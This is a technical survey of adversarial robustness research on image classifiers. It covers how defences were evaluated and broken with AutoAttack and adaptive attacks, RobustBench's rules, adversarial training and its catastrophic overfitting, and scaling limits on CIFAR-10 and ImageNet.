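Their results for two kinds of adversarial training show why testing at a single perturbation size can mislead. One network used the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other used TRADES, a variant that penalises the network when a perturbation changes its output. The PGD network was more accurate on clean pictures, with 87.3% against 84.9%. At 8/255, TRADES was more accurate under the basic iterative method, with 56.8% against 48.3%. It still led at about 13/255, but the PGD network led again at about 38/255, so the two accuracy curves cross at least twice.

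The first crossing matters more than the second because it involves a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy under attack. The second probably concerns very few pictures, since a similar PGD-trained network kept only 1% accuracy at 32/255.

Curves from different attacks can also give reason to doubt a defence. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 for some of the CIFAR-10 networks. "Ensemble diversity" averages several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes. 𝒩Attack uses no gradients.

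| Defence | FGSM | Basic iterative method | 𝒩Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 56.0% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 60.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| Ensemble diversity | 56.0% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| JPEG compression | 31.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |

When tested only with FGSM, ensemble diversity appears exactly as robust as PGD adversarial training. But it fails the fourth check of Carlini and colleagues, because the gradient-free attack found more errors than the iterative gradient attack. This suggests that a better gradient attack could lower its accuracy further, and one later did. JPEG compression also fails this check, as does TRADES, by one percentage point. In a later, stronger test, a TRADES network with the same clean accuracy had 53.1% accuracy under attack.

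Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. They count a defence as more resistant if its accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps rather than ten. This difference matters if the attacker pays for each query. It matters much less for a white-box attack because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker who can run 100 steps can nearly always run 1,000. For white-box attacks, the plot is mainly useful for checking whether the attack has run long enough.

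### AutoAttack

Many faulty tests came from badly chosen settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that anyone could run without having to choose settings. They first repaired two weaknesses of PGD, its fixed step size and its loss function.

Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps to explore the allowed region and then takes smaller ones to refine the best result. It works as follows:

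1. Start with a step of twice the budget, so 16 levels for a budget of 8/255.
2. Take signed gradient steps as in PGD, but combine three-quarters of each new step with a quarter of the previous movement.
3. Stop at set checkpoints to review progress. In a run of 100 steps, these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps.
4. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss so far has not improved since.
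5. After halving, go back to the picture with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

The only setting left to choose is the total number of steps. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD found more errors than the best of the six on 32 of the networks. Most of the networks it did worse on had masked gradients, and steps that stay very large work best on such networks.

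The second repair was a new loss. Cross-entropy fails when the logits are very large, as it did on Pang and colleagues' network. Croce and Hein removed this dependence on scale by dividing one logit gap by another. Their difference of logits ratio is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 9 and the others have 7 and 2, the loss is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 2) = −0.29. If every logit is 100 times larger, the loss is still −0.29. It reaches zero when the correct class ties with another and becomes positive when the network is wrong. The ballot readers have only two logits, so Mahmood and colleagues used just the top half of the fraction.

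Carlini and Wagner's loss also uses a logit gap, but does not divide it by anything. It did about as well as the new loss on most networks and never beat it by more than five percentage points. In its worst case, it left a network with 21 points more accuracy than the new loss did.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** runs once for 100 steps.
- **APGD with the logit ratio** aims at each of the nine highest-ranked wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each, using a slightly different denominator.
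- **FAB**, the attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, also aims at nine classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to change. A picture counts as robust if it survives all four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the other network, accuracy was 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack than in the original test, which had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

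The next table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under perturbations of about 8/255 and shows why the combination works better than any one attack. The k-winners-take-all network switches off all but the most active units in each layer.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
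| Pang and colleagues' new loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues' network | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The attacks gave similar results on the adversarially trained network, apart from Square Attack, which should do worse because it doesn't use gradients. On each of the other three networks, at least one attack failed badly. FAB found no errors on the k-winners-take-all network, whose clean accuracy was 79.3%. APGD with the logit ratio was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network.

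Croce and Hein also checked nine results for defences that use randomness. For three of them, they averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness can return them to the correct class. Randomness had little influence on the other six, so they attacked those networks without averaging. All nine reported accuracies were too high, seven of them by more than ten percentage points.

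AutoAttack is intended as the minimum test for a new defence and is not claimed to find every error. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that automatically combines AutoAttack's components, designed to achieve a high success rate in few steps. The program can find a better mixture of known attacks, but it does not create a new one for an unfamiliar defence.

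### The entry rules of RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. For the ranking to be reliable, Croce and colleagues had to exclude defences on which AutoAttack often fails. A network can enter only if it meets three conditions:

- **Its gradients are generally not zero.** This rules out defences that round their inputs, as thermometer encoding does.
- **It always gives the same answer to the same picture.** With a random defence, even the meaning of robust accuracy changes, because a picture can be right on one run and wrong on the next.
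- **It does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying.** This rules out defences such as Defense-GAN, because computing a gradient through the optimisation is very expensive or impractical.

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules exclude some ideas that might work, and they note that randomness can help with proofs of robustness. In their experience, though, defences that break these rules and have no proof of robustness usually make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They plan to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

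A defence's inventors must also publish a paper about it and give the organisers the trained network so that they can repeat the test. An entry without the network counts as unverified, and the organisers may remove it later. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed network, and the ranking then shows the lower accuracy. An earlier website relied entirely on attacks submitted by outsiders, but it received too few.

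AutoAttack also prints a warning, based on the fourth check of Carlini and colleagues, when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The warning means that the result may be unreliable. In 2021, the only listed network with this warning was the k-winners-take-all one. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starts instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

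### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence knew they had to test it with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defence papers with such an attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences to find out whether these tests were good enough, and got around all thirteen using only techniques that other researchers had already published.

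The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, with the main fault in each original test.

| Defence | Accuracy reported | Accuracy left | Main fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, 8/255 | 50% | 0.16% | Followed gradients that are valid only over tiny distances |
| Error-correcting codes, about 8/255 | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable loss |
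| Ensemble diversity, about 2.6/255 | 48% | 0% | Too few steps, and too small |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | Did not average over the defence's randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with detectors, 8/255 | 30% | 11% | Tried to fool every detector at once |
| The same, using only the detectors to classify | 55% | 37% | Same fault |

Several defences kept some robustness, but adversarial training could account for most of it. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, had 43.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 42.5% for the adversarially trained network without the blending.

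Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas and had passed peer review, rather than a random sample, so the results do not show what share of all defences would fail. But they reported every defence they had chosen. The inventors of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth group did not reply.

### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all defence replaces a network's ReLU units with a rule that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The version with the best reported results keeps 100 values in a layer of 1,000. A slight change to the picture can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump. The inventors designed it this way to make the gradient useless.

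They tested the defence with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy. They considered the second kind the strongest possible attack without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks of the same design can differ a great deal internally when trained from different random weights. An attack that queries the defended network directly avoids this problem.

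Their first attempt was ordinary PGD with 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit while moving a picture in a random direction by at most 0.1% of the brightness range. The gap stayed nearly constant between sudden jumps to new levels. The gradient correctly describes the slope of one flat section but contains no information about the jumps.

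To solve this, the attack measured the slope over a longer distance, at each step averaging over 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. The jumps largely cancelled out, and the average showed which way the loss rose overall. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network without adversarial training and 0.16% for the network with it.

This attack requires about two million evaluations per picture. The result also explains why AutoAttack had trouble with this defence. Square Attack did better than the gradient attacks because it compares outputs at separate points instead of following a local slope, but it needed far more tries than AutoAttack allows.

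As with thermometer encoding, the combined defence did worse than adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used to generate the training examples was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues found the same effect with ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and fills them in again.

### Error-correcting codes

Engineers use error-correcting codes to recover messages when some bits arrive wrong. Verma and Swami applied the idea to classification. They gave each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trained a separate network to predict each bit. The defence then picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions.

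With five digits, for example, "cat" might be 00111 and "truck" 11100. If the networks predict 00101 for a picture of a cat, one digit is wrong, but "cat" is still closer than "truck", which differs in three digits. Each network learns a different task, so the inventors expected a perturbation that fooled one would usually fail on the others.

The defence's inventors reported an accuracy of nearly 40% at a perturbation size of half the full brightness range, where the grey-square attack alone limits the true accuracy to 10%. They had plotted the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size and took its steep fall as evidence against gradient masking, but they overlooked that it stopped falling too early.

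Tramèr and colleagues found the reason in the code. Each network's output passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To compute the loss, the program then took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm. Some of these operations nearly undo each other mathematically, but the computer rounds large values along the way and the gradient is lost.

They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the attack and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on logit gaps. These changes alone reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20%. They then ran the attack five times against each of the nine wrong classes and counted it as successful if any step produced an error, even if a later step undid it. Together, these changes reduced accuracy to below 5%.

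Other combinations of networks did no better. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity used ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget. The attack could therefore move a pixel by at most the budget, which is half the width of the allowed region. Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different attack, developed after the defence was published, reduced it to zero. EMPIR, which takes a vote among three networks that store numbers with different precision, had a reported accuracy of 13.5% at about 26/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at about 8/255, so its true accuracy at the larger budget is at most 1.5%.

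### Detectors and the marks of a particular attack

Several of the thirteen defences try to recognise adversarial pictures and reject them. *The Odds Are Odd* describes one that adds random noise to the picture and checks how much the logits change. The paper reported that the logits of adversarial pictures change in an unusual way, and that the defence caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255.

This pattern depends on the attack. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network ends up far more confident in the wrong label than it is in its labels for ordinary pictures. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label again. The detector can recognise adversarial pictures of both kinds.

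Tramèr and colleagues aimed between the two. They took an ordinary picture of another class and changed the target picture until its logits matched:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²,

where x′ is the altered picture, x_t is the ordinary picture from the other class and z gives the logits. The altered picture then has ordinary confidence and, for the most part, an ordinary response to noise. The detector caught 17% of these pictures. When the attack also averaged over random noise, it caught none, although it still rejected some harmless pictures.

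A related detector accepts a picture only if random noise leaves its label unchanged and an attack can change that label with a small perturbation. The detector relies on the assumption that no adversarial picture can pass both tests. Tramèr and colleagues first made a picture that the network misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests. The attack reduced accuracy to below 1%, and the detector rejected none of the altered pictures.

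Matching also worked against a much more complicated defence, which ran each picture through several networks that reconstructed it, combined four scores for every class and rejected pictures with unusual results. Its inventors had attacked all the parts together and failed even with very large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four scores had much influence on the answer. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network processed the picture first, and they only had to match that network's internal values to those of a picture from another class. The later stages then treated the altered picture as if it belonged to that class.

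### Why defenders' own adaptive attacks fall short

Few of the faults in these tests came from a lack of tools. Tramèr and colleagues found that inventors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own. The test of mixup inference, for example, averaged adversarial examples from several standard attacks. This looked like an adaptive attack but did not account for the blending step that made the defence different.

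Inventors also made their attacks too complicated. They naturally tended to follow the gradient of a loss with one term for each part of the defence, but every added term is another place for a mistake, and the terms can conflict. Asymmetrical adversarial training has a separate detector for each class, and a picture only has to fool the detector for the class that the network picks. The inventors' attack tried to fool all ten detectors, which is much harder, and even maximising such a loss perfectly might miss an adversarial example. A simpler attack that chose one wrong class at a time and tried to fool only its detector was stronger.

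Researchers who have spent months on a defence also have little motivation to keep looking for weaknesses once an attack fails. Carlini and colleagues advise them to try as hard as they can at that point to prove their own defence ineffective. Carlini and colleagues also estimate that for every ten papers that propose a defence, only one re-examines earlier defences, so many defences are never tested by someone who wants to break them.

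Standard tests reduce this dependence on the inventor but do not remove it. AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defences. On ME-Net without adversarial training, it cut accuracy to 18.2%, close to the 15% left by the hand-built attack. But it only partly succeeded against two of the four, both of which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also cannot test detectors without changes, because it is not designed to get an altered picture past a second check.

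Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed test can be enough, because for any given attack someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. For instance, rounding a network's logits very finely barely changes the network, but it makes every gradient zero and so defeats any attack that relies on gradients. An attacker could remove the rounding or compare the outputs at two nearby points. The network would still pass an automated test that only follows gradients, although a researcher who read the code would notice the rounding at once.

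## Adversarial training: how far it lowers the curve and at what cost

Adversarial training was the main defence that still worked against the attacks of 2018. It has since raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 8/255, from almost nothing to about 75%, though networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The leading networks on RobustBench still use adversarial training.

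### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture x, with label y, by the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum covers every δ with a max-norm of at most ε.

The attacker solves the inner problem, finding the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss, and the defender solves the outer one. When the network misclassifies a picture, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the maximum loss for a picture is below ln 2, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

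For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation lowers the correct class's score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so the defender can subtract that amount from every score and train as usual. This penalises large weights, but mainly on pictures whose score is low enough that the subtraction noticeably raises the loss.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one training step goes as follows:

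1. Take a batch of training pictures and their labels.
2. Attack each picture using the network's current weights, with a random start and seven PGD steps of two levels each.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so treating it as fixed may look like a mistake. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies it. If φ(θ) is the maximum of g(θ, δ) over δ, and a single perturbation δ* reaches that maximum, then

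∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

A small change to the weights also shifts the worst perturbation slightly, but at a maximum such a shift has no first-order effect on the loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and a true maximum, but the loss of a ReLU network has kinks and PGD may find only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues still found that the method worked in practice, with the loss on attacked pictures falling steadily during training.

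Seven attack steps require seven extra gradient computations, which makes each training step about eight times as expensive as an ordinary one.

### Training on FGSM and on PGD examples

Training on FGSM would take much less compute than training on PGD. Mądry and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using their simple and wide networks.

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
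|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training on PGD examples cut the adversarial error of the wide network from 91.7% to 41.5%, but also lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Training on FGSM examples gave no protection against PGD.

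The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, which should not happen under an effective attack. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and produces only one pattern per picture, with almost every value changed by exactly eight levels. A network can learn to infer the label from that pattern, an effect known as label leaking. The training loss then falls even though the decision boundary stays close to the pictures.

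Attacks from other networks confirm this. When Mądry and colleagues made FGSM examples on an ordinarily trained wide network, the accuracy of the FGSM-trained one fell to 53.7%. Its own gradient was therefore less useful to the attacker than another network's, a sign of gradient masking. FGSM is reasonable to train on at small budgets, where the two attacks find similar perturbations.

PGD training also needs larger networks, because a boundary that lies some distance from every picture has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the classes. The smallest MNIST networks learned the digits well in ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every digit when Mądry and colleagues trained them on PGD examples.

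### The sudden collapse of fast training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived FGSM training by starting each attack from a random point within the budget, as PGD does, and then taking a single step. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The third column gives the typical change per pixel value, calculated with a formula explained below.

| Training attack | Step size | Typical change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
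|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8 levels | 8.0 levels | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 8 levels | 6.5 levels | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 10 levels | 7.1 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 16 levels | 8.0 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | – | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The best single-step result matched the 45.8% from Mądry and colleagues' training, which took almost three and a half days on the same hardware. When Wong and colleagues gave PGD training the same modern speed-ups, it beat the best single-step result by more than four points, although they concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective.

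In the two networks with 0.0%, accuracy under PGD rose at first and then suddenly dropped to zero. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping the first network's training before the drop preserved 38.9% accuracy under PGD, with 71.1% clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the network's loss became much less linear around each picture, as measured by the cosine between the gradient at the picture and the gradient at a random point within the budget. This cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. FGSM relies on this linearity, and without it the network trains on attacks that no longer harm it.

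Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps because it produces more varied perturbations. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD training but pushed every pixel change to exactly +8 or −8 levels. The network kept 50.6% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety did not matter. Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller on average. With step size α, the typical change per value is

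√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

This formula gives the figures in the third column of the table. The two settings with a typical change of 8.0 levels collapsed, and the two with a smaller change did not. Plain FGSM with a step of seven levels and no random start also did about as well as FGSM with a random start and a step of ten (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping).

A smaller perturbation only delays the collapse of training. With a random start, training still collapsed at budgets of 10/255 and above. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) shows that at 8/255 the random start delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by adding a penalty that keeps the gradients within the budget aligned.

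Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined how a network's weights changed as it lost robustness. Over 100 batches, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. After the collapse, moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones removed 69% to 77% of the network's accuracy under PGD but never changed the training loss by more than 7.5%. Minimising that loss therefore did little to push the weights back. The images with the smallest logit gaps tended to fail first.

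To prevent this collapse, Pan checks accuracy under PGD after every epoch and, if it has dropped too far, replaces the weights with their running average. This reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combined it with penalties on the difference between the logits of clean and attacked pictures. The combination prevented collapse in every run and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the penalties alone, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed.

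Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer, which fits the label-leaking account. The collapse can also affect training with several attack steps, although *SORA* (2026) describes it as more common with one. Single-step training is now fairly competitive. A method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its basic version needs only 2% more computation than FGSM training.

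### The curve beyond the training budget

A network trained at one budget also resists smaller perturbations, but its resistance to larger ones depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls smoothly as the perturbation grows, both below and above the training budget. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network at 0.3 of the pixel range (76.5/255). Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under their strongest attack at that budget, but it fell sharply just beyond 0.3.

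They found a likely reason in the first layer. This layer has 32 filters, each of which normally combines a small patch of pixels. The trained network used only three of them, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

ReLU(av − b)

from one pixel value v, where a and b are constants. The output is zero whenever v is below b/a, so the filter acts as a threshold.

Thresholds suit MNIST because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. If the threshold is at 0.35, an attacker who raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 does not change the filter's output. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can push every black pixel past the threshold. Many digits therefore have minimum adversarial distances just above the training budget, so the error curve rises abruptly there. Colour photographs contain many intermediate brightness values, so no threshold can remove the perturbation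 without removing much of the picture.

The same filters made PGD unreliable when Mądry and colleagues measured perturbations by Euclidean size. PGD found almost no adversarial examples even at size 4.5, although perturbations of size 4 can already change which digit a person sees. A Euclidean limit lets an attacker change a few pixels by enough to cross the filters' threshold, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow across it. An attack that does not use gradients showed that the network was much more fragile than PGD's results suggested, though still more robust than an ordinary one.

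Engineers can also train for a larger budget from the start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD at 16/255, and it kept 30.65% accuracy at that budget. The network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained at 8/255, kept only 18% at 16/255. The two tests used different networks and attacks, so the size of the gain is approximate. Training for a larger budget lowers clean accuracy further. When Wong and colleagues raised the training budget on ImageNet from 2/255 to 4/255, clean accuracy fell from 60.9% to 55.5%.

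At large budgets, some perturbations change what the picture shows, so training the network to keep the original label teaches it a wrong answer. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two pictures look, to generate attacks that should leave the true label unchanged. For perturbations that may change the true label, the training target is a mixture of the network's predictions for the clean and the attacked picture. This method improved on earlier ones at small and moderate budgets, with a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. Whether a perturbation within a given budget can change the true label also depends on the picture's contrast, which suggests that the same budget is more demanding for some pictures than for others.

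### Why robust training needs more data

The wide network of Mądry and colleagues fitted its attacked training pictures almost perfectly, yet failed on more than half of the attacked test pictures. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues measured this gap in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 47% accuracy on attacked test pictures, about 50 points less than on attacked training pictures. Its clean test accuracy was 87%, so overfitting mostly hurt its accuracy on attacked pictures.

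Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, a picture from one class is a fixed pattern of n values plus bell-curve noise, and a picture from the other is the negative of that pattern plus noise. The pattern's values are typically about 1 in size, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to n^(1/4). A linear classifier that uses just one training picture as its weights has an error of at most 1% on new pictures.

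The linear argument shows why that classifier is fragile. Its score on a typical new picture is about n. Its weights are mostly noise, so the sum of their absolute values is about n·n^(1/4), and an attacker can change the score by ε times that amount. Averaging k training pictures divides the noise in the weights by √k. The attack then fails if

ε·n·n^(1/4)/√k < n, which means k > ε²√n.

For a fixed small ε, the required number of pictures therefore grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs at least about ε²√n/log n pictures on this kind of data, so no other method can do much better.

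They also studied a model in which every pixel value is either −1 or +1. In this model, thresholding at zero removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and robust learning needs no extra data. On MNIST digits, adding a thresholding layer gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. Early successes on MNIST were therefore a poor guide to progress on photographs.

### Progress from 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

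Plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 images alone still gives about the same result as it did when it was introduced. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained this way has 85.0% clean accuracy and 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The large gains came from changes to the loss, the training data and the size of the network.

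The TRADES loss separates the two things that training has to achieve:

loss on the clean picture + β × (largest difference between the network's outputs for the clean and the perturbed picture).

The first term lowers the clean error, and the second lowers the adversarial error by pushing the decision boundary away from the pictures. A larger β gives more weight to robustness. Most recent record-holding networks used this loss.

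Extra data made a larger difference. Researchers use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, to generate millions of new CIFAR-10-style images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in a vision transformer's training data. The table gives the model's accuracy on clean test images and under 40 steps of PGD at 8/255.

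| Share of synthetic pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Both accuracies rose by about 17 points, as expected if a shortage of data had been limiting both. Vision transformers overfit easily on small datasets, so other designs may gain less.

Larger networks and longer training added a few more points. The following results are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and all four networks were trained partly on synthetic images.

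| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Modified WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer (2025) | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.6% | 75.3% |

MeanSparse, a method that adjusts a network's internal features after training, produced the most robust CIFAR-10 network listed on RobustBench in July 2026, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest network in the ranking dated from 2024.

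In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of the 2024 WideResNet with one that compares a picture's internal features with a reference point for each class. Wang reported that accuracy under attack rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

This result is less certain than the RobustBench scores. The new layer computes its reference points partly from the other pictures in the same batch, and its output can jump when a predicted label changes. Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates the gradient, so he also attacked two smoother stand-ins for the network and ran Square Attack. Many earlier defences with obfuscated gradients lost much more than 2.3 points under better attacks. Wang's test is also slightly weaker than the full AutoAttack, since the unmodified network scored 0.4 points higher in it.

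Gonçalves and colleagues added a small module that rescales the ResNet-18's internal values. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose by 9.5 points, from 49.1% to 58.7%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 3.0 points, to 47.3%. Most of the apparent gain came from making PGD less effective.

On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with Wong and colleagues' fast method in 2020 had 55.5% clean accuracy and 30.2% accuracy under PGD. By July 2026, the best listed network, a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse, had 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% under AutoAttack.

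### Scaling laws and a predicted plateau

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures. They then fitted a formula for the test loss L, which combines clean and adversarial performance:

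L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, but E remains however large both become. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are.

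The amount of computation is proportional to N × D, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger network and more data. The loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

With the fitted exponents, the best network size N grows as computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of pictures D grows as computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times as much computation, the best network is therefore about nine times as large and is trained on about eleven times as many pictures.

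Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice on new networks. The previous record holder had 267 million weights, which the formula suggested was too many for its computing budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder. With a larger budget, they trained the WideResNet-94-16 that reached 73.7%.

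The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. That is several hundred million times as many operations as their best network needed (just over 10²¹). They attribute the plateau to perturbations that change what a picture shows, and a small study with human participants gave a similar limit.

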